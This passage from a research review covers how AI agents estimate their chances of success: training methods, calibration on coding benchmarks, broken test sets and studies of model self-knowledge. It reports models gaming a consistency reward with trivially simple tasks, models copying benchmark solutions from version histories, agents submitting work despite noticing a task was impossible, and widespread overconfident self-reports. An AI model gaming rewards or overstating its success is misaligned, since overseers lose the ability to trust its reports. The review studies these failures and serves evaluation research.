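The paper compares two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate example answers, which contained the correct decision either alone, after an explanation by the same model, or after an explanation by a much larger one. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. "Ability kept" is its accuracy after training as a percentage of its accuracy before.

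| Training | Maths: macro F1 | Maths: ability kept | Science: macro F1 | Science: ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Supervised, decision only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Supervised, own explanations | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Supervised, larger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

The decision-only result shows why the new attempts were necessary. As Qwen3-4B trained on science, its decisions increasingly matched the original labels while its accuracy collapsed. It was learning to describe the original model's abilities, which it no longer had, so scoring it against the original labels would have made the training look like a success.

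The pattern varied by model. Decision-only training worked well for Qwen3-8B on maths, where it scored 0.76, compared with 0.77 for reinforcement learning, and kept 89 percent of the model's ability. For Qwen3-14B on science, training on the model's own explanations scored 0.61, compared with 0.57 for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also used a learning rate one-tenth that of supervised training, so it changed the model more gently. Yang and colleagues tested whether this explained its advantage by trying several ways to protect the model's ability during supervised training, such as lowering the learning rate or mixing in ordinary maths problems. For Qwen3-4B on maths, these versions kept 97 to 100 percent of the model's ability but scored 0.62 to 0.75, compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning in these runs. Preserving ability therefore accounts for only part of reinforcement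 learning's advantage.

The method needed one adjustment to work with the Qwen3 models. Reinforcement learning compared 16 responses to each question and favoured those with above-average rewards. If the model chose to solve in all 16, they received the same reward and it learned nothing. Training therefore began with questions on which the 16 responses disagreed. For Qwen3-4B, these were only 183 of the 2,260 maths questions. Without this first stage, Qwen3-4B scored 0.70 instead of 0.80.

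Training can change which questions a model solves without changing its average accuracy. Yang and colleagues checked for this in maths and coding. The "solvable" label changed for 4.5 percent of questions after training, while they would have expected 5.4 percent to change from retesting the original model alone. The ability to choose which questions to attempt also carried over to new subjects. Models trained only on maths or science chose to attempt 95 to 99 percent of easy Python problems and 11 to 33 percent of hard ones. Their choices matched their own success rates more closely than they matched an unrelated model's success rates, but this doesn't settle whether they have self-knowledge.

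A trained model takes little compute to use. Qwen3-4B produced about 151 tokens per maths question to reach a decision, which took 0.39 seconds, whereas the agreement methods needed five full solutions of up to 4,096 tokens each. On science questions, however, comparing five answers predicted success better, scoring 0.75 against the trained model's 0.64. Most of the work of training is collecting attempts beforehand. Five attempts at each of 2,260 maths questions make 11,300 attempts, which is manageable for short problems but not for payment repairs that take an hour each.

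### Using the decision to route questions

A model that delegates well can save money by answering most questions itself and sending the rest to a larger model. Yang and colleagues tested this on the 490 maths problems, using a large Qwen3 model to answer the delegated ones.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model answers everything | 60% correct | 69% correct |
| Random questions go to the large model | 65% | 72% |
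| Trained small model decides | 73% | 80% |
| Large model answers everything | 86% | 86% |
| Questions sent to the large model | 96 of 490 | 73 of 490 |

Qwen3-4B sent 15 percent of the questions to the large model and closed about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy. Sending the same number at random would have closed less than a fifth of it.

Delegation is useful only if the other model is more likely to succeed. In a separate test on science questions, Qwen3-1.7B failed 49.1 percent of the time. A larger model could have rescued 29.9 percentage points of this, and both models failed on the other 19.2. A perfect estimate of the small model's chances would therefore still lead to many wasted calls. The better rule is to delegate when

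larger model's chance of success − smaller model's chance of success > cost of the call,

with the cost expressed on the same scale. Yang and colleagues retrained the small model with rewards based on this rule, and it did better than the other practical methods they tried for the same number of calls. When they set the cost high, it stopped delegating altogether.

### Training on agreement alone

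Checked outcomes are often the most expensive part of training, so *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) started with only 100 checked examples and then rewarded the model for consistency instead. The model wrote tasks that it considered feasible or infeasible, then judged each task eight times. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority.

Over 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of whether its judgements were consistent rose from 33.6 to 43.0 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 39.2 to 48.3 percent. The paper's figure of a 28 percent gain for Llama is relative to its starting score. On an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, Llama's F1 score rose by about 7 points and Qwen's by about 6.

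A model could earn this reward by calling every task infeasible, because it would always agree with itself. The models found other shortcuts during training, such as writing very simple tasks or using words that made agreement likely, and Kale and Dhami added filters to remove those tasks. The outside test provides some evidence that the models learned more than consistency. However, the models had to judge whether questions were answerable, not whether they would answer them correctly, and the study didn't measure whether training changed their ability to solve problems. KnowRL may therefore make an agent's answers steadier, but it doesn't yet provide a success estimate for a task like the payment repair.

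### Scoring an agent's steps

An agent working on the payment repair produces a long series of actions, and each is an opportunity to predict trouble. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, adapted a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and a large model checks them. They reversed the roles, so that the agent writes and the draft model does the scoring:

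1. The agent writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a command to run.
2. Before the call runs, the draft model reads the text and calculates the probability *q* that it would have given each token. The token's *surprisal* is −log *q*, which is 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Two similar measures record how uncertain the draft model was and how far the token fell short of its first choice.
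3. A program summarises these measures over the last three steps in 50 numbers, keeping reasoning and tool calls apart.
4. A simple statistical model turns the 50 numbers into a score for how likely the call is to run without an error.

Before a failed tool call, the draft model was more uncertain than usual about the reasoning but less uncertain about the call itself. It is therefore important to measure the two separately. Averaging them partly cancels the signal and lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.71.

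On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the stated confidence of an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B had an AUROC of 0.57. The draft model scored 0.61 before training and 0.77 after training on 10,000 past runs. A method that used the agent's own token probabilities scored 0.82, but it wouldn't work for an agent that returns only text. For an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a draft model scored 0.69 when trained on the Qwen agent's runs and 0.76 when trained on the Claude agent's own runs. Training took about 50 hours of processor time, and scoring took about a tenth of a second per step.

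Grotov and Malykh then used the score to block risky calls and make the agent plan again. The share of calls that produced errors fell from 21 to 15 percent, and the agent used 14 percent fewer tokens, but the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 49 to 44 percent. On a set of data-analysis tasks, errors fell from 14 to 6 percent and the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 64 to 63 percent. These figures all come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

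Mistaken blocks help to explain the lost tasks. The system caught 72 percent of the calls that would have failed and blocked 14 percent of those that would have worked. Out of 100 calls with 21 failures, that means about 15 correct blocks and 11 mistaken ones. A call that returns an error can also be useful. For example, a test that reproduces the double charge is supposed to fail, but this system would count it as an error. An edit to the wrong file can run without error and leave the fault in place. The score can therefore serve as a warning about the next step, but it doesn't estimate whether the whole repair will succeed.

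### From single questions to agents

Researchers have tried only some of these methods on multi-step agent work. Kaddour et al. and Barkan et al. tested stated probabilities, and Mammen et al. tested predictions from internal states. Grotov and Malykh also cite two studies that used probes to predict faulty tool calls.

The results above for effort ratings, agreement and self-assessment training come from single questions or short programs, and they may not apply to longer tasks like the payment repair. A model that rates its effort after answering a question can see its whole solution, whereas an agent asked before the payment repair hasn't yet opened most of the files. An effort rating is still easy to try, because the team can request it in the same message as the probability and later check which better predicted the outcome.

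## How accurate success estimates are before, during and after a task

Two studies compared success estimates with results on hundreds of coding tasks. In both, the estimates were usually too high, but the studies' results seem to conflict on whether agents become more or less confident as they work.

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the 100 repairs from SWE-bench Pro needed changes to 107 lines of code across four files on average. The assessors were separate instances of the model that did the work. One saw only the fault report and the code before the work began. Others read either the record of the work so far or the finished patch. Another read the finished patch with instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate. Brackets in the table show 95 percent intervals where the paper reports them.

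| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
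| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Always answering 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25, and every estimate in the table scored worse than that. The best score was 0.26, for Claude after looking for bugs, and the worst was 0.77, for Gemini before starting the work.

### Before the work

Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99 percent, so they were almost no use for ranking repairs by likelihood of success. GPT and Claude ranked them somewhat better, but each model had at most 35 successes, so the uncertainty intervals for ranking accuracy run from roughly chance to fairly useful.

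Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on a much larger sample of 1,140 Python tasks, each a request for a single, fully described function. They warned each model that it might have to solve the problem later, and that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't.

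More capable models weren't generally better at estimating their own success. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. An operator who switches to a stronger model can therefore expect more successful repairs, but the model's estimates may not be any better.

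### During the work

The table gives Kaddour and colleagues' average estimates at three points in each run, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Steps completed | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |

Confidence fell in 71 percent of the GPT runs and 97 percent of the Claude runs, but these drops were not a useful warning because they were about as large in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones, so a large drop was, if anything, a slight sign of success. Gemini is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, although the size of the drop in a given run was not significantly related to the outcome.

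Claude's average estimate passed its actual success rate of 27 percent between the halfway and three-quarter points. An operator who measured only overconfidence at that moment would have found almost none, even though the estimates were still nearly useless for deciding which runs to stop.

The estimates then went back up. Claude's average rose from 17 percent at the three-quarter point to 61 percent for the finished patches from the same runs. A likely explanation is that the assessors saw different things. During the run, they read a record that included false starts and were asked about signs of confusion, whereas afterwards they saw a tidy patch. The last quarter of the work can't explain a jump of that size, because only 27 percent of the patches were correct.

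Barkan and colleagues had the agent assess itself as it worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls allowed per task. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually resolving the fault, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told it that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off separated successes from failures significantly better in their final estimates than in their first. Models that could reason at length did no better than the others.

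The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail. In an invented example, estimates might start at 60 percent for both groups, move to 85 and 65 percent, and end at 90 and 88 percent. The middle estimates would be the most useful, and the final ones the most overconfident. Several Sonnet models recovered some of their ability to tell successes from failures when asked to reflect on their submitted work.

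The averages for late steps combine new estimates from runs still in progress with old estimates from finished runs. If an agent finished after 20 calls, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to call 70.

A further difficulty is that an estimate made during the work may reflect how hard the task is without showing how well the current attempt is going. Suppose the agent tries the payment repair five times and, halfway through each attempt, estimates a 40 percent chance of success. That may be a good judgement of how hard the repair is, but it doesn't help the team decide which attempt to stop. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tests for the two separately. It describes a small model trained on household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a reward for confidence that matched the outcome. The model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail,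 but not which attempts at the same task would fail. On a second set of text-based tasks, it got somewhat better at telling attempts apart, but only early in the run. Kaddour and colleagues ran each model once per task, so their AUROC can't separate information about the task from information about the attempt.

### Why Claude lost confidence in one study and gained it in the other

Claude's confidence collapsed midway in one study and rose in the other. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies differed in at least four ways:

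| | Kaddour and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Opus 4.5 | Mainly Sonnet models, up to 4.5 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified |
| Assessor | A separate instance reading the record | The working agent |
| Prompt | Asked whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion | Gave the number of tool calls used and asked for the chance of success with the rest |

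The change of assessor probably matters. A working agent can still see its earlier reasoning and estimates when it gives a new one, so if it has just said 75 percent, it has some reason to stay near that figure. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that confidence exceeded the actual success rate with all three prompting methods it tested. It suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to, and cites a survey that found stated confidence became more inflated as an agent's record grew. A separate instance has made no such commitment and may read the same record as a list of things that went wrong.

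But GPT-4o was also assessing its own work, and its overconfidence fell, so the assessor's role alone doesn't determine whether overconfidence rises or falls. On 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that both GPT and Gemini gave higher success estimates to GPT's patches, so models don't simply favour their own work. GPT's estimates averaged 74 percent for GPT's patches and 51 percent for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 91 percent for GPT's patches and 72 percent for its own. GPT solved more of the full set, which justified some of this preference, but the estimates were too high in every combination.

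Finding the cause would require asking the working agent and a separate instance about the same runs, at the same points and in the same words. Until then, the team shouldn't assume that estimates from the agent doing the payment repair and from a separate monitor are on the same scale.

### After the work

Kaddour and colleagues found that AUROC was higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after it, for all three models. This hints that a finished patch is harder to judge than a task nobody has started, though one would expect the reverse. On one task, which concerned a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the assessor estimated a 45 percent chance of success before the work because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing the patch, the reviewer estimated 82 percent because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

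The evidence for a general rule is weak. The differences were 0.04, 0.02 and 0.09, well within the margin of error. Three models' differences would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, and these three models worked on the same tasks, so their results may not be independent. In Barkan and colleagues' test, four models' estimates were significantly better after the work than at the first step. A finished patch may mislead a reviewer who sees only the patch, but an agent that did the work can also draw on what it tried and what it skipped.

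Most of the reviewers' errors were overestimates, the more dangerous kind. In ordinary reviews, 72 percent of the estimates for failed patches put the chance of success at 70 percent or higher. Looking for bugs reduced this share to 45 percent. One of the failed patches was supposed to make a new identifier appear in a library's search results. An ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25 percent.

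The lower estimates could come from better judgement or just from greater pessimism. A reviewer who subtracted 12 points from every estimate would be less overconfident but no better at ranking the patches. Better judgement should lower the estimates more for failed patches than for correct ones. The table shows how far each model's estimates fell.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
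|---|---|---|---|
| Fall for correct patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall for failed patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| Probability of so large a difference by chance | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Calibration error, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error, looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

When asked to look for bugs, GPT became more pessimistic overall. An operator with past results could improve calibration more by rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates. Gemini and Claude seem to have found real problems in some of the failed patches, though neither difference is statistically significant. Looking for bugs cost 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review. The extra expense is worthwhile for a payment system if the search finds faults, but not if it only lowers every estimate.

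Asking several models doesn't protect much against wrong estimates either. Before the work, all three models put a repair's chance of success on the same side of 50 percent for 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. When they looked for bugs after the work, they agreed on 44 percent of the tasks and were correct on 38 percent of those.

### How much of the overconfidence comes from faulty tests

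An agent can write a correct repair and still fail because the test is wrong. Both sets of repair tasks have this problem. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved them reliably in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 16 percent of the whole set. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

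OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. AI agents and a researcher classified 27.4 percent of the tasks as broken, and software engineers who reviewed them separately classified 34.1 percent as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken overall.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a share *b* of the tasks is broken and that every broken task counted as a failure. If the reported success rate is *s*, then

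success rate on sound tasks = *s* / (1 − *b*).

With *s* = 35 percent and *b* = 30 percent, GPT's success rate becomes 50 percent. If its average estimate for sound tasks was the same 73 percent as for all tasks, its overconfidence shrinks from 38 points to 23. The same correction gives these results for all three models:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, reported | 35% | 22% | 27% |
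| Success rate, corrected | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| Overconfidence after the work, reported | 38 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence after the work, corrected | 23 points | 46 points | 22 points |
| Overconfidence after looking for bugs, corrected | 11 points | 31 points | 8 points |

The correction depends on three assumptions. The first is that the share of faulty tasks was the same in the 100 sampled tasks as in the full set. Because the sample was random, the full set's share could easily have been a few points higher or lower. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the full set that found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. Those figures would put GPT's overconfidence between 27 and 32 points.

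The second assumption, that every broken task counted as a failure, is almost certainly false. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose to 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least a third of the broken ones must have passed. Some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete repairs. Models can also find the answer elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories. If broken tasks pass at a rate *r*, the formula becomes

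success rate on sound tasks = (*s* − *br*) / (1 − *b*).

If a third of the broken tasks had passed for GPT too, its success rate on sound tasks would be about 36 percent, and the correction would almost disappear. Faulty tests at this rate could therefore explain at most about 15 of GPT's 38 points of overconfidence, if the third assumption holds.

The third assumption is that agents gave equally high estimates for broken and sound tasks. An agent might have noticed that some descriptions were vague and lowered its estimates for those tasks. Its estimates for sound tasks would then have been higher than 73 percent, and its overconfidence on sound tasks would have been larger than the corrected figure.

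Even under the assumptions most favourable to the agents, faulty tests can't explain all of the overconfidence. For GPT's estimate of 73 percent to be accurate, 52 percent of the tasks would have to be broken. The share of broken tasks would have to be 56 percent for Claude's estimate to be accurate and 71 percent for Gemini's. None of the audits found a share close to these.

Faulty tests also make the estimates look worse at ranking tasks. If a broken task always fails and the estimate doesn't reflect the fault, the task counts as a failure even though its estimate is no lower than usual. Under the same assumptions, removing these tasks would raise GPT's AUROC from 0.62 to about 0.66 for estimates made before the work and from 0.58 to about 0.60 for those made after it, which is still far from reliable.

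Wrong test results have less effect on the measured changes in confidence during a run. Barkan and colleagues compared the first and last estimates with the same outcome, so an error in that outcome shifts overconfidence at both points by the same amount. The Sonnet models' confidence would have risen just as much with perfect tests. Overconfidence also appeared on the 1,140 short Python tasks, which came from BigCodeBench, a different benchmark that OpenAI's audits didn't cover.

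OpenAI found that all the models it tested could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions. A model may be confident and succeed on such a task because it remembers the published repair. The company's payment code isn't public, so the model's estimates could be less informative on that code than on the benchmark.

### Outside coding

Few tasks outside coding have an automatic test of success, so there is less evidence about them. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues studied marking, where the standard is human judgement. They gave three models 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. Each model gave a mark out of 100 and a confidence from 0 to 100. These were single answers, not long agent runs.

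The confidence figures come from 153 of the assignments, which each model marked under 27 versions of the prompt. The degree-class figures come from the other 608.

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 76.5 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| Most common answer | 78 | 85 | 62 |
| Share of answers with that number | 39% | 47% | 56% |
| Correlation of confidence with size of error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
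| Same degree class as the human mark | 42% | 44% | 42% |

Each model gave nearly the same confidence rating to every assignment. Useful ratings would have been lower when the error was larger, but none of the correlations between confidence and error was clearly negative. Corsi and colleagues therefore left the ratings out of their analysis.

These averages are similar to those for the finished code patches, which were 61 percent for Claude, 73 for GPT and 77 for Gemini. The three families are in the same order, and two of the averages are within a few points of the earlier ones, even though the model versions were different and the work was completely different. With only three families, this could be a coincidence, but it would also fit if each family had a usual number for "fairly confident" that depended little on the task.

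The prompt didn't define confidence, so we can't calculate an exact calibration error. If we read it as the chance of choosing the right degree class, Gemini was overconfident by about 44 percentage points, GPT by 34 and Claude by 18. Human marks are also an imperfect standard. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the correlation between two human markers' marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93.

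Comparing repeated attempts wouldn't have helped here. When Claude and Gemini marked each assignment five times, they chose the same degree class every time for at least 98 percent of assignments, but matched the human class less than half the time. All the models also tended to overmark weak assignments and undermark strong ones, so another model would often have made the same mistake.

Confidence can be much more accurate for questions with a definite answer. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76 percent of 200 questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.10. A model with the same accuracy that gave 76 percent confidence for every answer would have scored 0.18, so Claude's confidence helped to identify its mistakes. The one human tester had an almost identical Brier score, though a single person is a weak basis for comparison.

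Models with similar accuracy weren't always equally well calibrated in that test. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 74.5 percent of the time, almost as often as its successor, but its calibration error was twice as large. Claude Sonnet 4 had a Brier score of 0.25, slightly worse than if it had given its own average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

### Newer models

The models in the two coding studies are now several generations old. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An agent whose success estimates still averaged 75 percent would have gone from badly overconfident to slightly underconfident without getting better at predicting which tasks it would fail. Lower overconfidence in newer agents would therefore be little evidence of better self-assessment unless AUROC also improved.

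More recent work has looked at whether a record of past results improves the estimates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, tested four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on nine sets of tasks. Three of the sets involved agents, and one of these was SWE-bench Verified. The method works as follows:

1. The model does the task, writes a short reflection and states its confidence.
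2. A program finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates how many of them succeeded.
3. The model reads the records of those tasks, including the lesson it wrote after each result, and states its confidence again.
4. The final estimate is the average of the past success rate and the new confidence.

The agent might estimate a 90 percent chance that the payment repair will succeed when only 30 of the 50 most similar past jobs (60 percent) did. If it then lowers its estimate to 70 percent, the final estimate is 65 percent, midway between the agent's new estimate and the past success rate.

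Averaged over the four models, this method had the highest AUROC and the lowest calibration error on all nine sets. On SWE-bench Verified, each model had only about 500 past runs, so the 50 "similar" tasks were a tenth of the record. The gain there may come more from correcting the models' usual overconfidence than from recognising a particular kind of repair.

On agent tasks, dropping the 10 percent with the lowest success estimates raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. The gain is largest when every dropped task would have failed. In that case, an agent with an overall success rate of *p* succeeds on *p*/0.9 of the remaining tasks, an improvement of *p*/9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 59 percent of SWE-bench Verified, so perfect estimates could have added at most 6.6 points there.

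More information about a new task doesn't always help newer models either. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long it would take them to rebuild a program. The models were given only the task description, or also the program's documentation, or also a sandbox where they could try things out. The extra information didn't consistently make the predictions more accurate, and it made Sol's predictions longer when they were already too long. These were estimates of time, so they are only indirect evidence about estimates of success.

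A success estimate should also allow for the possibility that nobody could complete the task as given. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving an agent built on GPT-5.5 command-line tasks they had altered so that something essential was missing or contradictory. In one, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but it also stopped, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26.

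In the other 28, the agent had noticed something that should have brought its estimate of success close to zero, but didn't respond correctly. If the bank's records of late confirmations no longer exist, the agent working on the payment repair might mention this in its notes and still submit a patch. The team could ask separately whether anything makes the repair impossible as described, and read the agent's notes as well as its estimate of success.

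## Whether an accurate report shows self-knowledge, and whether it is candid

Some success estimates are accurate enough to use, such as Claude Opus 4.6's confidence in its answers on ConfidenceBench. But accuracy alone doesn't establish that a model knows its own abilities or that it reports them honestly.

### The argument from accuracy

The argument for self-knowledge has two premises and a conclusion:

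1. The agent's success estimates match its results.
2. Only something that knows its own abilities could produce such estimates.
3. So the agent knows its own abilities.

Testing can establish the first premise, but the second is false, because estimates can match an agent's results even if they only reflect how hard each task is for anyone. Suppose the coding agent estimates a 90 percent chance of correcting a spelling mistake on the website and a 20 percent chance of rewriting the whole payment system, and succeeds only at the first. An engineer who had never heard of the agent could have given the same estimates after reading the two job descriptions. In the Rasch model, the probability of success depends on ability minus difficulty, so if most agents have similar abilities, difficulty alone predicts their results.

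Language models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models and found that two of them were, on average, both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths problems. Anyone who knew which factual questions one model would get right could therefore predict a second model's results with about 80 percent accuracy, without knowing anything about that second model.

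A model's answer about itself can also describe what others usually do. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a programming problem was to call any of a list of built-in functions. It answered 92 percent, reasoning that the usual solution calls one of them, max(). That may be true of most programmers' solutions, but Claude called a listed function in only one of five attempts.

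### Predicting oneself and predicting others

A stronger test is whether a model predicts itself better than another model predicts it from the same evidence. If they do equally well, the shared evidence is enough to explain their accuracy. If the first model does better, it may have information about itself that the second lacks, unless it is just better at prediction in general.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues ran this test on models that are now old. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models had to predict a small property of Llama's response to a new prompt, such as its second letter or whether a number would be even, without writing out any reasoning. Llama was right 48.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 31.8 percent. When the researchers reversed the roles,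 GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted it, so the advantage didn't come from one model being the better predictor. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples, so extra training data didn't close the gap.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, without training it on any new predictions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. This suggests that the predictions depended partly on the model's current state, not only on remembered examples.

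The advantage disappeared for longer responses. When models predicted the tone of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their response, they did no better than if they had always given the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model can work out its next word internally and then identify a property such as its second letter. That wouldn't work for a whole review, and a payment repair takes far more steps than a review. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?"

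The evidence for special self-knowledge is weaker for success estimates, which concern whether an answer is correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6 percent accurate and Qwen's 78.2 percent. But Llama got 78.3 percent of such questions right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate, and the similar scores show little about either model. When the models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers.

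Blandfort and Pawar compared a model's predictions about itself with those of an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, which saw the same record of the model's past behaviour. Across eight tests, the analyst's predictions correlated more strongly with what the model then did. The table gives these results, with percentages showing how often each prediction was right.

| What was predicted | Predicting itself | Another model's prediction |
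|---|---|---|
| Small properties of Llama's short responses (Binder and colleagues) | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Small properties of GPT-4o's short responses (Binder and colleagues) | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Whether Llama changes its answer under pressure (Binder and colleagues) | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Whether Llama answers an exam question correctly (Xiao and colleagues) | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Behaviour in eight tests, from the same record (Blandfort and Pawar) | correlation 0.19 | correlation 0.28 |

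Ashuach and colleagues found that, over all questions, a probe on a model's own internal states was usually no better than a probe on another model's states. This doesn't prove that self-knowledge is absent, because it can be hidden when both models find the same questions hard. They therefore also compared the probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There, the model's own states gave a small advantage on two sets of factual questions, with an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher, but no advantage on maths. One explanation is that models remember different facts but find the same calculations hard. They didn't test coding, which needs both memory and reasoning.

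There may also be little about an agent's abilities that only the agent could know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in a model's accuracy across exam subjects was specific to that model. That share was as high as 97 percent in tests of whether agents followed a company's policies, so a model had much more to know about itself in particular, but the models still predicted their own performance poorly.

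Training can make a model better at predicting its own behaviour without making it consistently better at this than other models are. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three open models to answer questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. All three improved, but a Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. With Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did on one of the tasks.

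Some evidence favours self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more helpful to a third model in predicting their behaviour, even when the other explainers were stronger. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained on insecure code could state that the code it wrote was insecure, without being trained to say so. But another model might have reached the same conclusion by reading the same training examples. Neither result concerns forecasts of success on a long task.

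### Tests without a second model

Other studies compare self-predictions with chance or with simple rules. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models which words they would list as associations with a given word, whether they would answer a sensitive request, and which of four exam questions they would find hardest. On the first test, the best model was right 63 percent of the time. The models overestimated how many of the words they would list. Since they didn't list most of the words, always answering "no" would have beaten the 50 percent that the study treats as chance.

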